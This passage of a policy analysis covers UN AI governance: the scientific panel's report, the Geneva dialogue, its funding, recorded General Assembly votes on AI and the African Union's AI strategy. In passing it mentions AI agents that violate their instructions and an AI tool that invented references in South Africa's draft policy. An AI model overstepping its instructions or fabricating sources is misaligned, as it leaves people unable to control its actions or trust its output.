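The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Much of the report covers risks that all countries share, such as AI agents that violate their instructions and the spread of AI-generated child abuse material. The passages on concentration are the most relevant to the coalitions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, close to Epoch AI's estimates. It also listed steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market, including the design of AI chips (Nvidia) and the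 manufacture of the most advanced ones (TSMC, in East Asia).

The members defined the AI divide as a matter of influence as well as access. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may get AI and still lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it suits local needs. They gave the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital that depends on a foreign system can do little about such an error except stop using the system.

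The Panel also acknowledged that suppliers can use other countries' dependence to coerce them. It argued that wider access to compute, regional development and investment in more languages would weaken "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and open new markets for suppliers. It added that building AI has become so expensive that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, money, chips and talent. These statements are useful to the G77 because the Panel includes two American and two Chinese members.

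It is unclear how far the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may go in giving such advice. The resolution rules out prescriptions, and the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. Yet the members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" in neglected languages and that a global fund may help. The Panel claims only a "broad consensus" for its text, so no member has to endorse every sentence.

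A greater weakness is the evidence available to the Panel. It reviews existing research and does not commission its own, and its members noted that studies of AI's effects mostly cover rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel can therefore say less about informal workers in Lagos or Dhaka. The members also wanted more research on the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware, because this is where many developing countries are involved in the AI industry.

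### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs had initially reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, a figure given in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). By the higher count, about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

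Preparation for the dialogue took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Because every state has a voice in the dialogue, capacity-building received more prominence than companies, academics and campaigners would have given it.

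Uruguay spoke for the G77, which had set out its demands during the preparations. In January it had asked for financing and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries", and for governments' priorities to remain central to the results. In May it called for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms", which is stronger than the "mutually agreed terms" its members had accepted twice in 2024. In Geneva, the South Centre went further and said technology transfer should be mandatory. It also wanted states to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries could control how others mine it and receive a share of the proceeds. Overall, it asked for outcomes that could be measured, financed and audited.

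The United States attended even though it had voted five months earlier against the Panel, whose report opened the meeting. Other countries sent ministers, while Washington sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Union's speaker defended the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

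The co-chairs wrote the summary, so no state negotiated or signed it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI could help countries develop if they build capacity as well as gain access; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The four points do not include the South Centre's demands on data and compulsory technology transfer, or any obligation on the states or firms that lead in AI.

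A more practical idea from Geneva was the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to connect existing AI initiatives through a UN partnerships hub. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, so that a developer in a small country would not have to certify its product separately for every market. A group of willing states could begin without American or Chinese consent.

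### Who pays

The Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new money. The resolution invites governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the UN's digital office, which coordinates the work, would apparently depend on voluntary money, including from technology firms, and that some experts worried about its independence.

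The Panel's acknowledged donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder set up. The list gives no amounts. It includes no AI developer, which answers part of the worry, but it also includes no developing country and neither the United States nor China. The Panel's secretariat says the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without these contributions. A majority in the General Assembly can create a body, but this one needed three rich governments and a foundation to do its work. The G77 could reduce this dependence with modest contributions, which its richer members could afford.

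Poor countries are not guaranteed help to attend the global dialogue. In February 2025 the facilitators suggested "active measures" to support their participation, but the final resolution only encourages donors to offer travel support. The Group of 77 was still asking for that support in April 2026, three months before the meeting. Many of the 163 delegations could probably rely on diplomats already stationed in Geneva, who can attend but are rarely AI specialists.

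Building AI capacity itself would require far more money. The Advisory Body had proposed a fund that would collect money and donations in kind, such as computing time, models and training, and pass them on below market cost. Guterres took up the idea in his 2025 report, but the fund was still only a proposal in July 2026. The South Centre called on governments to establish it, and the Panel mentioned that it might help. According to Lean, two networks of Southern civil society groups instead asked for a global public compute facility that researchers in developing countries could use through a network of AI centres. The Dialogue has no budget to create either the fund or the facility.

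### Whether the two bodies amount to more than talk

Supporters of the Panel often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), one of the Advisory Body's models, but the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes them hard to disown later. No government approves the AI Panel's text, so the United States cannot weaken it but has never accepted it either. The IPCC also reports to states that negotiate every year under a climate treaty, while the AI Panel reports to a two-day conference that is not part of any treaty.

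Neither AI body can inspect a company, impose a penalty or make a binding rule. The Panel's members observed that government experts mostly see the safety data that developers choose to share, and the Panel has no right to see more. The Advisory Body had wanted states to share information on serious AI incidents voluntarily through the policy dialogue, but the resolution does not mention incident sharing. Annual reporting is also slow relative to AI progress. The Panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, so a report may be two or three doublings out of date when the next one appears.

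Some participants come close to calling the arrangement a talking shop, with good reason. According to the Global Network Initiative, discussion groups at a meeting held alongside the Dialogue concluded that UN-style AI governance had created platforms for exchange but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion" to real influence for affected communities. In the Brookings discussion, some experts found the Geneva talks abstract, and participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

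Others in the same discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Tanner and colleagues also record the view that the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Discussion has some value for a country that had no part in any of the seven earlier initiatives. Its officials now have a free survey of the evidence that no company wrote, which they can quote to a supplier or in a negotiation. They also have a meeting where a White House representative responds to other governments.

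So far, the Panel and the Dialogue appear to have helped set the agenda for AI governance without constraining the United States. It has not changed any policy on chips, models or prices because of them, and it sent one official to Geneva. A more serious test will come after the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when the co-chairs are to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The G77 could try to turn these into the declaration it failed to get in 2025, and it has the votes to pass one without US support. But a declaration that the United States opposed would have little influence over the American companies whose conduct it was meant to change.

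## What recorded votes on AI show about the coalitions

To pass an AI declaration over American objections, the G77 would need its members to turn up and vote the same way. Recorded votes are the best evidence of whether they would. The Assembly adopted the two AI resolutions of 2024, and the 2025 resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue, without a vote. But military AI went to a vote in late 2024, and since then the United States has voted against four proposals on AI, two of them civilian.

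### How the count works

Abstentions and absences do not affect the majority needed, as long as at least 97 of the 193 members are present. Committees never need a two-thirds majority. The plenary needs one for the important questions listed in the Charter, which do not include AI governance. Opponents of an AI text could propose adding it to the list, but that would take a majority, and with a majority they could usually defeat the text itself.

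A government that dislikes a text but does not want to offend its sponsors can abstain or send nobody, and either choice lowers the number of yes votes the sponsors need. Some absences are involuntary, because a state that owes two full years of UN dues loses its vote. On the day in February 2026 when the Assembly voted on the Panel's members, it noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit.

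### Why a state calls a vote that it will lose

A state can benefit from a vote it loses. The sponsors can no longer claim, as the American ambassador did in March 2024, that all 193 members agreed, and the losing state can later argue that it never accepted the text. Britain used a vote this way in November 2026, when it told a committee that the result showed a draft on AI lacked consensus. A state also risks little by voting no, because the text would not bind it either way.

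Washington now does this routinely. In November 2025 its delegate told the Second Committee that the United States would disengage from most of that committee's resolutions. In the First Committee the same autumn, 49 of 63 proposals went to a recorded vote, according to the UN. The Third Committee voted on 41 of 56, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that "almost all previously consensual resolutions" had gone to a vote. In March 2026 even a resolution on International Coffee Day went to a vote, passing by 150 to 1, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026).

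An American request for a vote is therefore weak evidence that a particular text worries the US government. Its diplomats' statements about their vote are better evidence, and they have said a good deal about AI.

### Military AI and the American reversal

The main recorded votes on AI since 2024 are these:

| Date | Body | Subject | Result | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First Committee | AI in the military domain | 165 to 2, 6 abstaining | North Korea, Russia |
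| Late 2025 | General Assembly | AI in the military domain, second resolution | Passed, 5 against | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Late 2025 | First Committee | AI in the command of nuclear weapons (later resolution 80/23) | 118 to 9 | Include Argentina, France, Israel, Russia, United States |
| February 2026 | Plenary | Members of the Panel | 117 to 2, 2 abstaining | Paraguay, United States |
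| November 2026 | Second Committee | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue | 79 to 57, 47 abstaining (42 in Russian reports) | Include Canada, Japan, Paraguay, United States |

The 2024 UN resolution on military AI placed few demands on states. It provided for states to help developing countries voluntarily by sharing good practice, and for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The United States voted for it, but voted against a similar resolution a year later. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that US delegates said the later resolution risked leading towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The new resolution was not much more demanding, but the Trump administration, which wanted American dominance in AI, had replaced the Biden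 administration in January 2025.

After its reversal, the United States voted with Russia and North Korea, which had opposed the text from the start. Only Burundi and Israel joined them, so most US allies did not follow Washington. The large majorities in favour did not persuade the United States either, and if anything its position hardened between the votes.

These votes show less about the developing countries' coalitions, because none of the texts came from them. The Netherlands and South Korea tabled the 2025 resolution on military AI, according to the UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico, which left the G77 in the 1990s, led the text on nuclear command. Egypt voted for Mexico's text but regretted that the search for common ground with the nuclear powers had made it much less ambitious. Most of those powers voted against it anyway.

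BRICS members split in a 2024 UN vote on military AI. Russia voted no, and Ethiopia, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The other members voted yes or did not vote. The split is unsurprising because the group includes countries with very different armies and enemies, but it means that a shared position on civilian AI does not carry over to weapons.

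### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly had to approve the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts. It would normally have done so without a vote if no one objected, but the United States forced a vote and urged other delegations to vote no.

The American delegate objected to both the selection procedure and any UN role, according to an automatic transcript of the full speech, the UN's *General Assembly* (2026). Member states had not had enough time to find candidates, the delegate said, and the selection had happened behind closed doors. The delegate also argued that the Compact and the Pact for the Future should never have called for the Panel and the Dialogue. "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate," said Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, according to AP (2026). She added that Washington would not cede authority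 to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The procedural complaint was probably secondary, since a longer selection process would not have resolved the second objection. The delegate also said that the United States had consistently opposed the frameworks behind the Panel. But the United States had not asked for a vote when the Assembly adopted the Compact in 2024 or created the Panel in August 2025.

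The US delegate spent much of the speech promoting a programme to export American AI hardware, software and applications, backed by export credit, development finance and dedicated World Bank funds, and said that American AI "enables sovereignty". Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, also appealed to sovereignty, but asked for comprehensive international frameworks that would fully include developing countries in governing AI, which the United States opposed. The group also wanted the Panel's advice to help its members gain "technological autonomy", which is hard to reconcile with buying a complete American system.

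Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with Russia and China.

The 117 yes votes were 98% of the yes and no votes but only 61% of the UN's membership, because 72 members did not take part. Many of those 72 must have belonged to the G77. The group has 134 members, all of which could vote except Palestine, a UN observer. If the 27 EU countries, Britain, Russia and Mexico all voted yes, as their statements and AP's report suggest, at most 87 of the yes votes came from the G77, about two-thirds of its 133 voting members. The number is probably lower, since Australia, Canada, Norway and others outside the group had also welcomed the Panel.

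States that miss a vote give no reasons, but some may have wanted to avoid offending Washington. Many G77 missions are tiny, so others may have had nobody free that afternoon for a vote whose result was certain. The second explanation probably accounts for more of the absences, because turnout was far higher in the committee vote that November, when the text was more controversial and delegations had a dozen others to decide. Even so, the G77 made its statement on behalf of 134 countries, and at least a third of its voting members did not back it with a vote.

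### The Russian draft

On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft of 13 paragraphs. Its title, as reported in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), mentions only support for the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft would affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and call for human rights to be protected throughout an AI system's life. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing countries.

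The committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". The higher figure is more plausible because it means 183 states took part, similar to the 184 in the vote on trade and the 183 in the vote on dust storms at the same meeting.

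The 79 states that voted yes were 58% of those voting yes or no, but only 41% of the UN's members. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 yes votes. If all the abstaining states had voted no, the draft would have failed by 79 to 104, so its passage depended on states abstaining instead of opposing it.

At most 76 of the 79 yes votes came from G77 countries, or 57% of the group's members able to vote, because Russia, its co-sponsor Belarus and Mexico are outside the group. The abstentions probably came mostly from the G77 as well. Only 60 UN members are outside it, and three of them voted yes. The 57 no votes roughly account for the rest, so unless many G77 countries voted no, nearly all the abstaining states must have been G77 members.

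Governments' explanations make more sense of the result than the numbers do:

- Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. It had welcomed the Panel in February, and it evidently did not want a new resolution to rewrite the terms agreed in 2025.
- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. This is the same gap in travel funding that the G77 had complained about before the first one.
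- Paraguay voted no, as it had in February. It did not speak in February, and EconoTimes reports no explanation from it in November. Its government is close to Washington and recognises Taiwan instead of Beijing, which may be reason enough. In 2025 it had also stressed to the Second Committee that UN development goals were voluntary and subject to national sovereignty.

Zambia's abstention is the most revealing of the three. Zambia had founded the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building with China, but it abstained when China voted for the Russian draft. It wanted funding, which the coalitions have always found harder to obtain than votes, and it did not think a text that offered none was worth supporting.

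The opponents objected for different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Of these countries, only the United States had opposed the Panel in February. Most of the 57 countries that voted with the United States in November did not share its view of the UN and AI, and were defending the arrangements that Washington had voted against.

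Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, gave Sputnik a different account. He said the supporters were countries that wanted a digital future without dictation from "a handful of states and corporations", and that the West was looking for pretexts to delay. This is partly plausible, since accepting the objections to timing would also postpone any decision on sharing technology. But it does not explain why so many developing countries abstained.

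The committee's vote is not final. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December 2026 and apparently had not done so by 5 December. Plenary results rarely differ much from committee results. In 2025, for example, a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East passed by 171 to 3 in committee and 173 to 3 in the plenary, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's list, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). But the Russian draft has a much smaller majority, so a larger turnout could still change its margin.

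### What the sponsor changes

The same committee approved a text on international trade and development at the same meeting by 134 to 3, with 47 abstentions. The G77 sponsors this resolution every year, and support has been steady, with 129 yes votes in 2024 and 124 in 2025. The G77 can evidently gather well over a hundred votes. It can also defeat amendments, as in November 2024, when the committee rejected changes that the EU and the United States proposed to a text on digital technologies, by 100 to 66 and 107 to 57, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*.

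The Russian draft received 55 fewer yes votes than the trade text at the same meeting. Dislike of Russia does not explain all of the gap. Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for the draft, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), and Mexico's reservation would have applied whoever had written it. But the sponsor affects what happens before the vote. A G77 text first goes through negotiations within the group, where a country like Zambia can insist on a paragraph about funding. Russia is not a G77 member. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored its draft, whereas China's 2024 resolution had 143 sponsors by the day of adoption.

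Which countries sided with the United States also depended on who sponsored the text. One country supported it on the Secretary-General's text, while 56 did on Russia's. In November 2025, only Argentina supported it when the committee passed a resolution on digital technologies for development by 174 to 2 (UN, 2025). A G77 that wanted to isolate the United States on AI would do better to write the draft itself and agree the wording with the Europeans beforehand, although this would give them some say over how far the text goes. It could instead pass a stronger text with a smaller majority, as it has done on tax.

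African states did not act together either. Burkina Faso sponsored the Russian draft, Egypt voted for it and Zambia abstained. The African Group had no common position to enforce, and the G77 as a whole had not adopted the draft, so the result was not a rebellion against the group. It shows what happens when a country in a coalition's wider circle acts in the coalition's name without first getting its agreement.

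### Whether aid buys votes

Governments may also vote for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the aid they receive. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele compared American aid with the voting of 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. They separated types of aid because they reasoned that a government should value cash it can spend freely more than a donor's project. They found strong evidence that American aid had bought votes, mainly through general budget support and grants that did not have to be spent on American goods. They found no comparable pattern for aid from the other G7 countries.

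American aid and a country's UN votes can be linked even if the aid doesn't change the votes. Washington may reward governments that already agree with it, and a new pro-American government may both receive more aid and vote differently without either causing the other. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) partly avoided this problem in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* by studying countries that rotate through the Council's two-year seats. A country's American aid rose by 59% on average while it held a seat and fell back soon after it left. A country's sympathies are unlikely to change on that timetable, so the aid was probably a response to the value of its vote.

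A vote on a non-binding AI text is worth far less, so Washington has less reason to pay for one. The February 2026 vote offers a rough test. The United States described its AI financing to the whole Assembly and, in the same speech, asked members to vote against the text, but only Paraguay joined it. This fits the 2008 findings on untied cash, because export credit for American chips is tied to buying them. The United States had also closed its aid agency, USAID, the year before. Still, some of the 72 absent governments may have stayed away in the hope of a data centre, which the tally would not show.

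### From votes to positions

Researchers have usually judged where states stand by counting how often two countries vote alike. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017) showed in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* that this score depends on the agenda. If the General Assembly holds more votes on Palestine one year, most countries will seem to have moved away from the United States, even if no government has changed its mind. Studies of vote-buying that use such scores have the same problem.

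Their alternative places every state on a single line, from support for the American-led liberal order to opposition to it, in each year from 1946 to 2012. In simplified form, the reaction of state *i* to resolution *v* in year *t* is

β*ᵥ* × θ*ᵢₜ* + random error,

where θ is the state's position on the line and β measures how strongly the resolution divides states along it. Each resolution also has two thresholds. A state whose reaction falls below the lower one votes yes, between the two it abstains, and above the upper one it votes no. When the Assembly passes the same resolution year after year, the model keeps its thresholds fixed, so that a changed vote counts as a change in the state and not in the question.

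On military AI, most countries voted yes in both 2024 and 2025, while the United States went from yes to no. A count of matching votes would show those countries moving away from the United States. If the two texts were similar enough to treat as the same question, the newer model would instead show that the United States had moved.

Both methods rely on recorded votes. Frank Häge and Simon Hug argued in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (2016) that leaving out texts adopted by consensus distorts the picture, because the share of decisions put to a vote changes over time. That share has changed sharply since 2025. A data set of recorded votes for 2023 would miss most of what governments agreed on, while one for 2026 would include votes on subjects such as coffee.

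Placing countries along a single line also explains their votes on AI poorly. Russia and the United States are at opposite ends, but both voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, while nearly every country between them voted yes. On the Russian draft a year later, France and the United States voted the same way for largely different reasons.

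## The African Union's continental AI strategy

African states split over Russia's draft in November 2026, although they had shared an AI strategy since the African Union adopted one in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a plan for what African governments should do at home. It gives diplomats little guidance on how to vote at the UN or what to demand from the countries that lead in AI.

### How 55 states agreed on one text

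Work on the strategy began in 2019, when African communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI. The next step listed in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) came in November 2023, when the ministers approved an outline. The Executive Council, usually made up of foreign ministers, told the Union's permanent staff, the AU Commission, to finish the full text quickly. Commission officials wrote it with a task force from the Union's agencies, Africa's regional economic blocs and two UN bodies, UNESCO and the Economic Commission for Africa, and held online consultations in April 2024.

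Experts had therefore settled most of the content before the ministers met online from 11 to 13 June. The African Union's press release *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says that the ministers unanimously endorsed the text, along with an African Digital Compact intended as the continent's joint contribution to the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Executive Council adopted both in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Arthur-Mensah's *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa* (2024) reports that Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Accra that the Union had sent the strategy to the UN to set out Africa's position.

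The strategy went from outline to adoption in eight months, which is quick for 55 governments, probably mainly because it commits them to so little. It also did not need to be ratified. The Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, dates from 2014 but entered into force only in June 2023 because enough states had to ratify it first. The strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy and sets no penalty for those that do nothing. The Union could hardly impose sanctions, because it would have trouble showing that a government had broken a text made up of recommendations.

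### What the strategy contains

The strategy has fifteen action areas, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Benefits | AI in public services; in sectors such as farming, health and education; in private companies; support for start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; skills; research; media literacy and reliable information |
| Governance and risk | Laws and institutions; ethical principles; technical standards for safety |
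| Investment | More public and private money for AI |
| Cooperation | Among African states; in global AI governance; partnerships with the rest of the world |

Only two of the fifteen, participation in global governance and outside partnerships, are mainly about relations with the rest of the world.

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. Governments and the Union were to spend 2025 and 2026 on national strategies, fundraising, training and new institutions. That preparatory phase is almost over. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects, the expensive part, starts in 2028.

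The strategy notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africa's population. It recommends national data policies, regional data pools and a common instrument for moving data between African countries. It also suggests seeking financial and technical help from the companies that profit from African data, but does not propose that foreign companies pay for the data or share what they have collected.

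In its section on language, the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy describes the spread of English-language models as a kind of domination by the worldviews of advanced countries, and as a threat to African languages and cultures. It calls on governments to support digitisation and language technology for African languages, including those with little written material online.

The strategy clearly describes Africa's shortage of computing capacity but proposes weak measures to address it. Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023, existing centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand, and power cuts are common. The strategy recommends investment in computing, but the actions it lists are mostly studies and forums to attract investors. It sets no targets for chips, power capacity or shared computers.

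The risks listed in the strategy include bias, job losses, surveillance, election manipulation and the water and power that data centres use. Dependence on AI developed outside Africa may also undermine national sovereignty. The strategy's boldest remedy is an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build new large-scale systems likely to affect African societies. But companies outside Africa build almost all such systems, and the strategy gives the board no way to make them apply.

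The drafters also worried about autonomous weapons and about military AI that wrongly predicts a conflict, leading each side to arm against the other. They noted that few African countries take part in international talks on these subjects, and proposed an expert group, a centre for AI safety and security and an annual conference. The Stimson Center's policy brief *Priorities for Africa* urged the Union to join UN discussions on lethal weapons.

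### What the strategy asks of outsiders and of Africans

The strategy's section on investment says AI in Africa should rely mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". Its chapter on partnerships plans to raise money from foreign governments, development banks, foundations and global companies, including for a regional fund. These aims are compatible only if African money comes first, and the strategy acknowledges that private African investment is still insignificant. It does not estimate what carrying out the strategy would cost.

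The Union asks development partners to support African uses of AI and to help build datasets, computing capacity, skills and research. It also wants a larger African role in global AI governance, where most meetings take place in rich countries and travel is expensive. The strategy sets no amounts or deadlines for these requests, and it makes no demands about export controls, prices or compulsory technology transfer.

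The strategy gives Africans a longer list of tasks. Governments are to declare AI a national priority, write strategies and regulations, keep skilled people from leaving and raise money at home. African companies are to invest. The Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, fund research on risks and build common positions before major international meetings. This division is sensible because the African Union has authority only over its own members, but it leaves very little in the strategy that a dominant state could grant or refuse.

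### National strategies

Six African countries had stand-alone AI strategies when the Union adopted its own: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. At least four more have followed, bringing the total to at least ten of the Union's 55 members. Kenya and Nigeria have published plans (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*), and Ghana and Zimbabwe launched theirs in 2026. Poor countries are furthest behind. Of the 25 that the World Bank classes as low-income, most of them African, only Rwanda had a dedicated strategy by June 2026, according to Whitehead (2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

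More countries are preparing national AI strategies. Gabon was still reviewing a draft with development partners in late November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). Mozambique finished public consultations on its draft in June. South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 after readers found that AI had invented some of the references, and it now aims to have a new version in January 2027.

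The Union's strategy may deserve only part of the credit for the new plans. Its annex lists countries that were already taking steps towards an AI policy in 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, which would probably have finished anyway. Gabon, Mozambique and Zimbabwe are not listed, so the strategy is more likely to have prompted them to act, though UN agencies were also encouraging governments to develop AI policies.

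The plans also differ greatly in substance. Kenya aims to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's Defining Pairing* (2026) reports that Ghana has committed $270 million, including $250 million for a national computing centre. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved an ethical charter in November 2026, according to *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026). A study by the French development agency AFD and the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation working on digital law, found that none of the bodies in Zimbabwe's strategy was operating earlier that year. iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026) summarises the study as showing that African governments are writing strategies faster than they can build the institutions to carry them out.

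*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a law centre at Kenya's Strathmore University, praises the strategy's principle of putting local needs and talent first. But it calls the principle's flexibility double-edged, because countries at very different stages of development need specific guidelines on how to apply it, and the strategy leaves them to work these out alone.

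### Continental bodies and computing centres

The main new continental body is the Africa AI Council, which was not on the strategy's own list. African leaders endorsed the idea of the council at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. It was to operate under Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments with corporate members. The organisers missed their first deadline for naming its members. Its structure and powers were still unclear in January 2026, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

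The council has since started work, with six working groups on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (Africapreneurs, 2026) describes the council as now leading AI policy coordination across the continent. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, a partner organisation, launched a network of officials, researchers and companies to help the groups with specific problems. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, presented the network as support for work already under way. The first projects had no dates yet.

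The Union has appointed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union*, a commentary from the region, doubts that the Union has the institutions to turn the strategy into binding policy. There is little public sign of the ethics board. The strategy's deadline for creating the advisory board is the end of this month.

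Computing centres have advanced faster than institutions, but countries are building them separately. Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa’s Next Strategic Investment Battleground* (2026) reports that Nigeria opened a large AI data centre in Lagos in the second quarter of 2026, the first of its kind in West Africa, and that a separate national hub offers shared computing power. Zambia is developing a national centre with the Chinese company Huawei. iAfrica's *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* (2026) reports that a consortium in Uganda, with support from Nvidia, plans a 100-megawatt centre beside the Karuma hydropower plant, which is expected to begin operating in phases from late 2026. Africa still has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and an estimated 98% of its data goes abroad for processing.

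### Money promised and money paid

The largest promise came at the Kigali summit, where leaders announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. According to Katusiime's *Kigali AI Summit backs $60bn fund*, the fund aims to support start-ups, expand internet access and digital infrastructure, create 500,000 jobs a year and lift 11 million people out of poverty by 2030. The summit's declaration had 54 signatories, 52 of them countries.

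Nine months later the fund existed largely on paper. News Ghana reported that it was still unclear who would contribute, how the fund would work and how its managers would prevent corruption. Apparently nobody has reported a payment into it since. If the 52 governments had to raise the money alone, they would owe an average of about $1.15 billion each, more than four times what Ghana committed to its own strategy. Many could not afford that, as African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024 and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. A Moroccan official was more hopeful, saying that the organisers had at least worked out the cost.

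| Initiative | Target | Announced | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | April 2025 | Largely on paper in January 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates' AI programme for Africa | $1 billion | November 2025 | Just over 10% being deployed in November 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | February 2026 | Preparing to start in five countries |

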